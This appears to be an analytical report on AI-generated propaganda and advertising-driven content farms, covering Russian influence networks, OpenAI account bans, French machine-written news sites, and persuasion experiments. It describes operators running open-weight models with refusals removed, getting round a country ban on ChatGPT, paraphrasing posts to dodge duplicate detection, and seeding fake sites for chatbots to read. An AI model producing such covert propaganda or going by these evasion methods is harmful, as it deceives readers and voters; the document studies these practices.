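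The change of sources also makes it difficult to say what caused the change in topics. Fox News and The Gateway Pundit cover different stories, so the topics could have changed even without AI. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October also changed the news, although guns and crime still became more prominent when Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators were probably also using AI in the earlier period, since Linvill and Warren found signs that they were already translating Russian articles with it in May 2023.

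The entropy result needs particular care. Wack and colleagues used a program that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates the share *p*ᵢ of each topic in an article. The article's entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

which is zero if the article has only one topic and rises as it divides its attention more evenly among several. With natural logarithms and only two topics, an increase from 0.29 to 0.45 means that the smaller topic grows from 8.5% of the article to 16.6%. Entropy was higher after the switch for every number of topics that the researchers tried, from 4 to 48.

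The increase is better evidence that individual articles mixed more topics than that the site as a whole covered more of them. Wack and colleagues interpret it as a broader range of coverage, but they calculated entropy for each article and then took the average, so a site with one article on each of 28 topics would score zero. Inserting a complaint about drug companies into a war report, as DC Weekly's model did, could raise the average without adding a new subject to the site.

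### Whether the rewritten articles were less convincing

To test whether the extra volume had lowered quality, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. They recruited 892 American adults online, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation, and kept 880 after excluding people who had rushed or failed an attention check. Each participant saw articles from only one period and rated their agreement with an article's main claim, and the credibility of the website, from 1 to 5.

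Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility was almost the same, differing by 0.012 on a scale converted to 0–1 (*p* = 0.513). Participants were no less willing to share the rewritten articles.

A difference may still exist even though it was not statistically significant, and ten articles are a small sample from a site that published thousands. However, the comparison was demanding for the model because the copied articles came from established outlets experienced in persuading readers. The finding is consistent with laboratory studies of machine-written propaganda. It applies to the filler, not specifically to the invented scandals, and participants read the articles because researchers asked them to.

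### From one site to hundreds

The BBC, working with Clemson University, exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. By the following March, similar sites with names such as the *Miami Chronicle* and the *Boston Times* had appeared. The security company Recorded Future calls this network CopyCop, while others call it Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) identified twelve sites, which had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, not counting those on DC Weekly. Dougan said he owned new sites of this kind but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation.

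The operators used a familiar method but now varied it by audience. Most of the sites appeared to upload articles automatically every hour. More than 90 articles on a site aimed at British readers contained the same leaked instruction to criticise the French government's liberal policies from a conservative position. All of these articles came from two French outlets, so the operators probably had a separate instruction for each source.

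Public exposure had little effect on the number of sites. Recorded Future published its findings on 9 May 2024, and the operators registered another 120 website addresses, nearly all between 10 and 12 May, according to *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The new sites had more than 1,000 invented journalists and could publish a rewritten article within 24 hours of the original.

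The first sites had used a program that counted visitors, which helped researchers find the rest of the network. After the exposure, the operators left it off the new sites, probably for that reason, and so lost detailed data on their traffic. Without such data, it would be much harder for them to optimise for engagement.

The network then spread to more countries. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 new sites between January and September 2025. They included 94 aimed at Germany, at least 141 posing as French news outlets and 35 aimed at the United States. A fake fact-checking organisation published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before.

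The number of sites measures the network's capacity better than its influence. Only six of the 35 American sites had carried the network's own invented stories or received any mention on social media. The others published rewritten news and were available if the operators needed them. Operators also reuse web addresses. CheckFirst's *Noise Without Effect* (2026) identified at least 72 sites in November and December 2025, many attacking Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Seventeen of their web addresses had also hosted fake news sites aimed at French municipal elections.

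### Models that no company can switch off

The operators later stopped depending on OpenAI. By 2025, Recorded Future considered it very likely that they were running their own copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3, modified by others to remove refusals. The evidence included leaked messages that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, Dougan's own statements, and code visible in his interview with French television. This is good evidence that the operators ran a model themselves, but weaker evidence of which version they used.

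GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* reports that the US Treasury Department sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that the department linked to Russian military intelligence. The department said that the organisation had built its own AI server to avoid detection by foreign web hosting companies.

At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan said he also wanted a separate model because he considered Western models biased against Russia's point of view. He said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune a model with.

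Some CopyCop sites published messages in which the model asked for clearer instructions, and one supposed exclusive about a planned Russian attack ended with a note describing its tone as "objective and factual". Recorded Future suggests that removing refusals may have made the models worse at following instructions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DC Weekly had published similar notes when it was apparently using OpenAI's model. In both cases, a person reading the articles before publication could have removed the notes.

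### The Pravda network and readers that are not people

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency Viginum calls Portal Kombat, spread some CopyCop stories further. The story about the planned attack first appeared on two CopyCop sites. A Slovenian branch of another Russian influence network repeated it, followed by the Pravda Balkan website. The Pravda network also repeated CopyCop's false 2024 claim that Ukraine's president had bought a former residence of King Charles. This evidence does not establish how the Pravda sites write their own articles.

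Repeating a story on many sites can make it look as though several outlets have confirmed it. Such sites may also be meant for chatbots to read. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a coordinated network of fake local news sites covering political races in 14 American states. Researchers believe its purpose is to make chatbots favour certain candidates. If so, a site could succeed without any human visitors, and its visitor count would not measure its influence.

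### What OpenAI has found operators doing

Outsiders can usually examine only published text, whereas a company that runs a model can examine what users asked for. OpenAI's reports show that operators use ChatGPT mainly for short posts, comments and office work, and less for long articles than the DC Weekly case might suggest.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is the fullest recent account. People who were very probably in Russia got around OpenAI's ban on access from the country and used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. They generated posts and replies for five platforms and asked the model to hide signs that the writers were Russian. The institute's website published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia.

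OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website attributed to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of them under the wrong author's name. The site's articles did not come from ChatGPT, and its operators were still copying, as DC Weekly had before September 2023. Copying suits a fake research institute because real academic work looks more authoritative than a model's imitation.

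Operators linked to China also asked for help with administrative tasks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who generated social media content and also asked the model to write code for logging in to several platforms automatically, extract lists of usernames, and polish their work reports.

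A model that refuses one task may still help the same user with others. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. These reports gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort than the requests for propaganda alone would have revealed.

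That case is one of four covert influence operations covered in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which notes that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Another involved Rybar, a Russian media network on Telegram and X. Glavnoe's *OpenAI banned a set of accounts that generated Russian propaganda content* (2026) reports that at least some of the banned users were probably in Russia.

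Researchers without access to a company's records have found similar uses. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) identified at least 400 accounts on X that posted slightly different versions of the same messages in support of figures and policies of the second Trump administration. People have long run such campaigns by copying and pasting one message. A language model can rephrase the message for each account, so software that looks for identical posts will not link the accounts.

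### What account bans and threat reports leave out

A ban removes an operator's access to one company's model, and some operators come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after the company had disrupted it. This time the operators used ChatGPT to write instructions for making videos, apparently with other companies' models.

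It is often unclear whether a new group of accounts belongs to an old operation. In a case involving posts about technology and tariffs, OpenAI found that one account had shared the same images as a Chinese operation it had reported in October 2025, but OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection. Without such proof, nobody can calculate how often banned operators return. These reports also do not compare an operation's output before and after a ban. The supposed Burke Institute, for example, could lose access to ChatGPT but keep its website, copied articles and Telegram channels.

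All these cases come from operators who were caught, so they are unlikely to be typical. If a model added a note revealing that a model wrote the text to 0.5% of its articles, a site that published 10,000 articles without checking them would publish about 50 such notes. An operator who published only 100 unchecked articles would have a 61% chance of publishing none, and one who read each article before publishing it could remove them all. These notes therefore make careless mass production much easier to find than small, careful campaigns.

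Company reports have a different bias, because each company sees only the use of its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) acknowledges that the company is only one part of a larger system. OpenAI's staff could not have seen the articles that CopyCop generated on private servers. A fall in reported cases could mean that fewer people were misusing models, or that more had moved to models nobody was monitoring.

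### Which material reached an audience

Within the operations that researchers have found, the most widely seen material was generally not the text that models produced in bulk.

| Material | How the operators made it | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cartier story, October 2023 | Video with a false witness | Over 1.5 million views for one TikTok post |
| Story about King Charles's former house, April 2024 | Article written for the purpose, probably by a person | Over 250,000 views for one post within 24 hours |
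| News on CopyCop's new sites, May to June 2024 | Articles rewritten by a model | Little or no sharing on social media |
| Promotion of the Burke Institute, reported in August 2026 | Posts written by ChatGPT | Low numbers of views for typical posts |
| Fake Iranian threat to an Armenian data centre, July 2026 | Video imitating military messages | Over 1.6 million views |

This does not rule out that a model could write a popular story, because the operators chose which material to promote. They gave the invented scandals to sympathetic influencers but did not promote most of the rewritten news. A report on a routine vote in Congress would have attracted little attention whether a person or a model wrote it. Reach can also depend on a single account. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026) found that one post accounted for more than 1.4 million of the Iranian video's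 views, while two earlier fake videos about the same data centre had attracted much less attention or relied on a few familiar accounts.

The most valuable readers for a covert campaign may be people with audiences of their own. Wack and colleagues note that members of the US Congress repeated a false story, spread in part by DC Weekly, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. A fact-checker told the Taipei Times (2026) that some local outlets repeated invented stories before Armenia's election in June 2026 because they mistook the sources for real media. A site full of plausible routine news makes that mistake easier, even if hardly anyone reads the routine news. Pashinyan won re-election, but the result alone cannot show whether the stories reduced his vote.

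## Observed use by websites that live on advertising

Networks of content farms are easier to count than state-linked influence operations. Their pages must be visible to search engines, readers and advertisers, so investigators can find them too, and can often use web records to tell which sites share an owner. However, outsiders can seldom check how much these networks earn.

### From a trending story to an advertisement

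Most of the networks that journalists have described work in roughly the same way.

1. The operator picks a subject that already attracts readers, often by watching what established outlets have just published.
2. A language model translates or paraphrases the article. According to Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, operators paraphrase so that nobody can accuse them of publishing duplicate content.
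3. The site publishes the result under the name of an invented journalist, usually with a generated portrait and a suitable biography. At the South Florida Standard, a supposed local news site that Harrison Dupré covered for the technology site *Futurism*, the entire staff consisted of such inventions.
4. A search engine or recommendation feed shows the headline to readers. An operator can improve the odds by taking over a web address with an honest history, or by posting several versions of one story.
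5. Readers who click see advertisements, and the operator gets a share of what the advertisers pay. Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, describes a second source of income. Pages rank higher in search results when many other sites link to them, so some operators sell links.

Outsiders rarely see the instructions that such a site gives its model, but the operators of AutoBait, a network of more than 200 lifestyle sites, left theirs in code that any visitor's browser could read. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026, *DV Exclusive*) analysed this code on behalf of DoubleVerify, a company that checks where its clients' advertisements appear. AutoBait's operators used the model to produce quizzes and slideshows, such as lists of the warning signs of an illness. They told it to begin with the most shocking points, put strong emotion into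 every paragraph and request pictures that looked like amateur snapshots. They asked for accurate questions in the quizzes but did not mention accuracy in the instructions for articles.

Text was a small part of what these pages cost. The longest slideshows had 56 slides, each with a generated image that cost 4 cents, so the images cost $2.24 in total. Generating the roughly 3,700 words would cost about 5 cents at the price of GPT-6.2 Sol. Each slide had room for eight advertisements, so a reader who viewed every slide would load at least 448. If advertisers paid a dollar per thousand advertisements, about five such readers would cover the cost of the page.

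Many of AutoBait's web addresses had belonged to genuine sites whose owners let the registration lapse. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that one was connected to a financial blogger who had died. An old address can attract visitors who remember the original site and can keep that site's standing with search engines.

### The French investigation

At the beginning of 2024 Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist, began receiving automatic alerts about articles on news sites he had never heard of, whose journalists turned out not to exist. Writing for the French news site Next.ink and working with his students, he had identified about 75 machine-generated news sites by May 2024. The list grew to 1,000 in February 2025 and more than 4,000 in July 2025. By July 2026 it contained more than 15,000 sites in French, about 1,500 in English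 and a few hundred in other languages.

Manach looks for several signs together rather than using automatic detectors, which he finds too often flag human writing and miss generated text. He checks how many articles an author publishes, at what hours, and whether there is any trace of the author elsewhere. He looks up the publisher in the site's legal notice, then searches registration records and advertising account numbers for other sites with the same owner. The writing matters less to him, though heavy formatting, lists of frequently asked questions and a chatbot's tone all count against a site.

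These criteria work well for finding sites that publish faster than people can write, and for linking sites with a common owner. They do not include whether the articles are true. Manach also keeps the full list secret so that operators do not notice and move to new addresses. Outsiders therefore cannot check how often he is wrong.

The number of sites overstates how many people are involved. Jordaan reports that fewer than 300 publishers, mostly one-person or very small businesses, launched more than 75% of the sites. About 100 of them run more than 20 sites each. The largest networks have more than 10,000 sites, mainly used to sell links or to influence search engines and chatbots. An owner who registers 1,000 addresses for this purpose adds 1,000 sites to the list, even if nobody reads them. The list can also grow because the search improves, since one advertising account number may lead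 to dozens of sites that have existed for months.

Operators who do want readers aim mainly for Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles in Google's apps and on Android phones. The practice started early in France because some operators sold video tutorials in 2023 and 2024 on how to get into the feed. Manach found that in the summer of 2025, almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most were machine-generated, as were a third of the 120 technology sites that Google News recommended most.

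The French audience measurement company Médiamétrie found in December 2025 that 15 to 16 million people a month visited the 250 most recommended of these sites, and that three-quarters of these visitors were at least 50 years old. By April 2026, the sites had 23 million visitors a month. Manach puts this at almost 40% of French people, but it is closer to a third of France's population of about 69 million. Someone who clicks once in a month counts as a visitor, so the figures are weak evidence of how much people read.

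Manach says that two operators earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. He thinks Google's system wrongly counted readers as interested when they stayed on a deceptive article to examine it and write complaints. This is a guess, since he cannot see inside the system, but time spent on a page does not show whether a reader is absorbed or angry. That is another reason to doubt the Baidu researchers' use of dwell time as evidence against clickbait.

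Many of the false stories were about money or food. According to Waugh, Discover recommended articles claiming that France would abolish banknotes in October 2025, that grandparents would lose the right to give their grandchildren money, and that the state would take money from people's savings to pay for the war in Ukraine. Other articles accused supermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat and washing rotten food in bleach. Some were absurd, such as a report of a giant dodo-like predator beneath the Antarctic ice.

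The supermarket stories came from one operator who published thousands of articles a day. Manach believes that the model invented the headlines, just as the models trained only to win approval sometimes invented details in the laboratory. He says other operators knowingly publish fakes. An operator who never reads his own site may not intend to deceive shoppers about meat, but the effect on them is the same. Professional journalists have also repeated such inventions, including a story that cars over ten years old would soon need an annual inspection.

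These sites can harm other publishers even when the articles they publish are accurate. More than 40 French media organisations brought a legal complaint against one site, accusing it of copying some 6,000 articles a day.

### Brown Brothers Media

Operators can also buy a trusted name, a practice older than the current models. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* describes a Serbian entrepreneur who ran more than 2,000 revived sites, including the site of *Apple Daily*, a well-known Hong Kong newspaper. Brown Brothers Media went further and bought titles that were still publishing.

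Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, founded the company in the early 2020s. It began with a small number of sites, several of which the brothers had started themselves, such as Ideapod and Global English Editing. AV Club's *Read This* reports that they moved to Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap, and hired freelancers in Southeast Asia to write large amounts of text cheaply.

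Former insiders said the company dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026, *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*). It then bought more titles as its production became more automated (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*). This makes commercial sense because a network that generates its articles doesn't need a new staff for each title, as a publisher that employs people does. It pays mainly for the name, the existing readers and the standing with Google.

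Its purchases included *Space Daily*, the technology site *Silicon Canals* and *VegOut*. The founder of *VegOut*, who had run it for about ten years, complained that the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website". Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of machine-generated articles a month across the network, and also found plagiarism and invented first-hand accounts.

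The company published under more than 50 invented authors, many with false professional credentials. Some authors' life stories were contradictory across articles. A human ghostwriter would probably remember an author's basic biography, but a model that writes each article separately has no access to the previous one unless the software supplies it.

Brown Brothers Media said in May 2025 that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month. At the half-cent per view assumed earlier for a single article, they would earn $250,000 a month. The page-view figure comes from a press release about the company's purchase of another title, *DMNews*, so the company had an incentive to choose a flattering number. The figure also predates some of the best-known purchases, including *VegOut*, so it is a poor measure of the network's size when *Futurism* investigated it. AV Club, summarising that investigation,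 puts the network's monthly page views above those of the American broadcaster NPR and close to those of *The Washington Post*.

Most of the network's traffic seemed to come from Google. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, found its articles at the top of Google News's personalised page. The headlines were often extremely long and emotionally manipulative, and many slight variations on one story crowded out other outlets. Posting variations lets the operator optimise for engagement without running its own A/B tests, because the feed detects which version attracts readers.

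The network came to a halt within two weeks of the investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before publication | The company deletes dozens of author profiles and articles after questions from *Futurism*. Google offers the reporters a generic comment and takes no lasting action that they can see. |
| 17 September | *Futurism* publishes its investigation. |
| 24 September | Google begins a general update of its defences against spam. |
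| 30 September | *Futurism* reports that the company has stopped publishing, at least for now. |

Google appeared to treat the network differently after the investigation came out. It is hard to tell whether Google targeted this company or the general update affected it, and the owners may have stopped because of the publicity alone.

The company eventually admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, published in November 2026, adds that the company kept publishing machine-generated stories, credited to an "editorial team" or to real people at a rate no person could manage. This may describe the weeks before the halt, so it does not show that the company's network has started again.

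### Scripts for YouTube

Operators also use generated text to make cheap videos. A model can write the script and other software can add a voice and pictures, so an operator with one successful formula can produce new episodes with little extra work.

*AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes YouTube channels that apply such a formula to American politics. Their videos claim that states run by Democrats are collapsing, with large companies fleeing California, shops running out of food and teachers resigning in large numbers. One channel reported that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California, a claim CNN debunked in January 2026. Some of the videos have hundreds of thousands of views.

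The choice of subject fits the results of the Upworthy tests on headlines that attack a group the reader does not belong to. It would suit either a business seeking views or a political campaign, and the videos alone do not show which purpose the makers had. The view counts also come from the successful videos, whose revenue can cover the cost of many cheap ones that fail.

### What the counts measure

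NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, found 49 machine-generated news sites in its first count in 2023. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* puts NewsGuard's March 2026 total at 3,006 sites in 16 languages. Jordaan reported the latest total, 3,749, in July 2026. DoubleVerify measures advertising as well as sites, and Flynn and Fischer (2026) published its figures in October in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*.

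| Who counts | What they count | Result | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manach | News sites in French that appear machine-generated | More than 15,000 in July 2026 | Writes about the sites and helped develop a free browser warning |
| NewsGuard | News and information sites with machine-written text and little or no human supervision | 3,749 in July 2026 | Sells advertisers information about such sites |
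| DoubleVerify | Sites with low-quality machine-generated content | More than five times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier | Sells a tool for avoiding such sites |
| DoubleVerify | Monthly advertising requests from such pages | 184 million in January 2026, 834 million in September | The same |

Manach's total for one language is four times NewsGuard's total for 16, probably because they differ in how widely they search and what they include. Many of the sites on Manach's list exist mainly to sell links. NewsGuard's own figures can also be hard to reconcile. Winsome Marketing's *There Are 3,000 Fake News Sites Running on AI* cites NewsGuard as finding 300 to 500 new sites a month, but NewsGuard's total rose by only 743 between March and July, or fewer than 200 a month. Old sites may have closed, or growth may have slowed.

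DoubleVerify's figures also require careful interpretation. Traffic to the sites rose fourfold while the number of sites rose more than fivefold, so the average site had at least a fifth fewer visits than a year earlier. A page sends an advertising request when it has a space to fill, so the number of requests does not measure readers or sales. A page with many spaces sends many requests, and sends more each time the advertisements refresh. Fewer than two million complete readings of AutoBait's longest slideshows would be enough to generate 834 million requests.

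Both companies sell protection against the sites they count, so they have a commercial interest in high counts. Better detection tools can also raise a count by finding older sites that were missed before. Still, NewsGuard's total more than doubled in the year to March 2026 and Manach's nearly quadrupled in the year to July, so the number of sites is very likely growing fast, though how many exist at any given time is much less certain.

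### Poor articles and misleading ones

None of these measures counts misleading articles. In 2024 a journalist at 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 to build a news site that automatically rewrote other outlets' technology stories. The site published dozens of articles within a week. They took other publishers' work, but they were short, grammatical and, as far as the journalist could tell, accurate.

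A false byline misleads readers about who gathered the news, even if the story is correct, and leaves them with nobody to hold responsible for mistakes. Global News' *AI ‘journalists’ start to appear in Canada* describes "Geneviève Tremblay", an artificial Quebec correspondent credited with several stories a day.

Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that most stories on Quartz, a business news site, carried the byline of one real person, which appeared on more than 50 stories a day. That leaves less than ten minutes per story in an eight-hour day, so careful checking is unlikely even with a real author named, though this does not prove that any particular story is false.

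Unlike accurate copy, an article about the end of French banknotes leaves readers who trust it with a false belief about their own money. A count of machine-generated sites can include both without distinguishing between them. To separate them, someone would have to compare a random sample of articles from these networks with their sources. None of the published counts does this.

At the 3% rate of invention that Cheng and colleagues found, a site that rewrote 6,000 articles a day would publish 180 faulty ones without anyone intending it. If the feed favours the most startling headlines, faulty articles will also make up a larger share of what readers see than of what the site publishes.

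### What Google and the advertising firms did

Google's rules do not depend on whether a machine wrote an article. In 2024 the company told 404 Media, for *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*, that it did not focus on this question. A spokesman told Waugh in 2025 that Google acts against content whose main purpose is to manipulate search rankings, whoever or whatever wrote it. He added that its systems keep search 99% free of spam and exclude the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content from Discover. These claims are compatible with Manach's finding about the most recommended sites, because a filter can stop almost all spam and still let through a few hundred sites that attract millions of readers.

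Google enforced the rules more often in 2026, releasing spam updates in March, June, August and September. These updates are meant to catch material that its ordinary ranking system misses. The August update took just over two days to roll out. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes it as aimed at pages that sites had generated in bulk to attract searches. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026) found that some sites lost a huge amount of visibility, and that the loss could extend to the AI answers above Google's search results.

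The September update began only 37 days after the August one. Google said it would take about two weeks instead of the usual two days. In *Google September 2026 Spam Update Phase Two Hit September 30th*, Schwartz (2026) identified one wave of losses between 25 and 27 September and another on 30 September, when several site owners reported a sudden drop.

Most of this evidence comes from consultants whom affected sites pay for help. The consultants have a reason to stress the danger, and they hear from the sites that suffered losses. Gabe's four case studies do not name the sites, so no one else can check them. Losses can also be temporary. Machine translations of Reddit discussions fell sharply in Google's results after updates in May and June, then surged back in several countries during the September update.

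The broader figures suggest that enforcement hurt individual sites but didn't stop the business as a whole from growing. The French sites' audience increased between December 2025 and April 2026 despite the March update, and DoubleVerify recorded its large rise in advertising requests during a period that included the first three updates. Growth might have been even faster without the updates, and some of the traffic may not have come from Google. But an operator who loses one site can easily open another. Gabe says that a site can recover if its owner removes the spam and waits, usually for months. A new automated site cost $365.63 in 2024, so for an owner with no reputation to protect, replacing a site is usually cheaper than waiting for it to recover.

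Google revised its guidance again on 1 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that Google now calls it "critical" for people to check the facts in all machine-generated content, including titles and descriptions, before publication. Publishers that comply would have to pay a reviewer again, and the reviewer's wages are by far the largest cost of a machine-written article. But Google cannot see whether anybody read a draft, so it can only look for likely results of not checking, such as errors and implausible numbers of articles.

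Lily Ray, a search consultant, took the new guidance as a sign that a much larger update was coming. In December 2025, three months before the March update, she had predicted strong action against machine-generated content. Like Gabe, she works with companies that Google has penalised.

Advertising firms try to keep advertising money from sites that publish low-quality AI content. DoubleVerify offers a tool that keeps its clients' advertisements off sites it classifies this way, and NewsGuard launched a continuously updated list of such sites with Pangram Labs, a company that makes detectors. These services protect the advertisers who pay for them, but others can still buy space on the sites. DoubleVerify found that Synthetic Echo, an earlier network of more than 200 sites, sold its space through several advertising exchanges, the automated markets that match pages with buyers, so removal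 from one exchange would have left it with the others. Some of the network's web addresses imitated well-known names such as ESPN.

Google has a conflict of interest because its AdSense service sells the advertisements on many of the French sites that Discover recommends. It could stop sending readers to a site and stop selling its advertisements, but it would lose its share of the advertising revenue.

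The growth in advertising requests does not show whether blocking works, because a page sends its request before any advertiser decides whether to bid. A network could send four times as many requests as before and still earn less.

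## Experiments on whether readers click, believe and share

Researchers study whether people believe and share machine-generated news articles by giving texts to randomly chosen groups and questioning them afterwards. Visitor counts for a news site do not measure either response. The experiments measure a text's effect on people who read it, but not how many people would have opened it.

### Propaganda written by an early model

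In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles written by a language model with real propaganda. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the American border with Mexico. For each topic, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci one or two sentences containing the original article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate. The model wrote three articles per topic.

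In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each participant rated the main claims of four of the original articles without reading anything about them, then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims.

| What participants had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
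| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt that a fluent English speaker had improved | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles per topic, from the improved prompt | 52.7% |

Once a person had either improved the prompt or discarded the two articles that missed the point, the difference between the generated articles and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

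The 52.7% figure is less realistic because the researchers picked the best articles by how participants responded to them, and an operator could do that only by testing articles on readers first. Picking the highest of three results also favours articles that scored well partly by luck.

Reading one article nearly doubled agreement, probably in large part because of the choice of topics. Few Americans know much about medical supplies in Syria, so a single article may have been most of what a participant had ever read on the subject. Participants also answered right after reading, so the survey did not measure how long the belief lasted.

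### Newer models and fixed texts

GPT-3 davinci is several generations old. Newer models write much better, but they do not seem to be much more persuasive in a fixed text, such as an article or a post. Some experiments also took place years before publication. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues published *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* in 2025, but they ran its three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

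The participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message in favour of it. The models' messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points and for a ban on assault weapons by 1.8, compared with a message on an irrelevant subject. Messages by ordinary people raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points, which is not significantly different from the models' results. These shifts look much smaller than those in the propaganda experiment, but the two scales are not directly comparable, and people also have firmer opinions about gun control than about Syrian medical supplies.

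About 94% of people who read a model's message thought a human had written it. Compared with readers of the human messages, they rated the supposed author as better informed, more logical and less angry, so a text can persuade without being sensational.

In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) used a newer model, GPT-4o, and a much larger sample of 27,227 people in 27 European countries. In May and June 2025, each participant judged eight short illustrated news items about the war in Ukraine. Half were true and half false, and GPT-4o had produced half of each.

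| News items | Rated mostly or completely real | Participants willing to share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 57% | 34% |
| False | 34% | 26% |
| By people | 44% | 29% |
| By GPT-4o | 47% | 31% |

Whether an item was true mattered far more than who had written it in all 27 countries, with little variation between them. The researchers gave the model a headline and asked for a short text and a picture, so they tested how well it could present a falsehood, not whether it could invent a convincing one.

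Whether an item was true affected belief more than willingness to share. On the four-point scales, false items scored 0.45 points lower than true ones for belief and 0.18 points lower for willingness to share. Stefkovics and Gere point out that a stated intention to share differs from actual sharing, which also depends on what a platform's algorithm shows people.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The study had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from writing messages that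 were coherent and stayed on topic. This fits the results for GPT-3's propaganda, which fell short of the originals mainly because a few articles were poor or missed the point.

The models of 2026 are well beyond the range Hackenburg and colleagues tested, so the pattern may not hold for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion, that models are at least as convincing as non-experts and can match human experts in fixed text.

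Models can be more persuasive than human experts in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes this to the amount of information a model can supply while the other person waits. When the researchers restricted the model's output, its persuasiveness fell to the human level. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted how persuasive it was, whether a person or a model made them. A model's speed would help an influence operation that argues with people individually more than it would help a content farm, because someone writing an article has time to look up facts.

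### Changing the tone and balance of a real article

Most of these experiments compare a model's text with a human's. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, instead tested what happens when a model distorts a genuine news story. They used GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to produce four versions of an article about local US emergency managers who no longer counted on help from the federal disaster agency. Each version had either a neutral or an extremely emotional tone and presented either several viewpoints or only one. A separate group of 45 people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

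Participants rated the article, learned that a language model had altered it, saw the original and then gave a second set of ratings. Trust ratings use a scale from 1 to 7. The emotion ratings are from the first set and use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | Trust before disclosure | Trust after disclosure | Disgust | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 5.38 | – | 2.62 | 2.84 |
| Neutral, balanced | 5.27 | 5.49 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
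| Neutral, one-sided | 5.20 | 4.87 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| Extreme, balanced | 5.44 | 5.09 | 3.36 | 3.40 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 5.42 | 4.87 | 3.36 | 3.53 |

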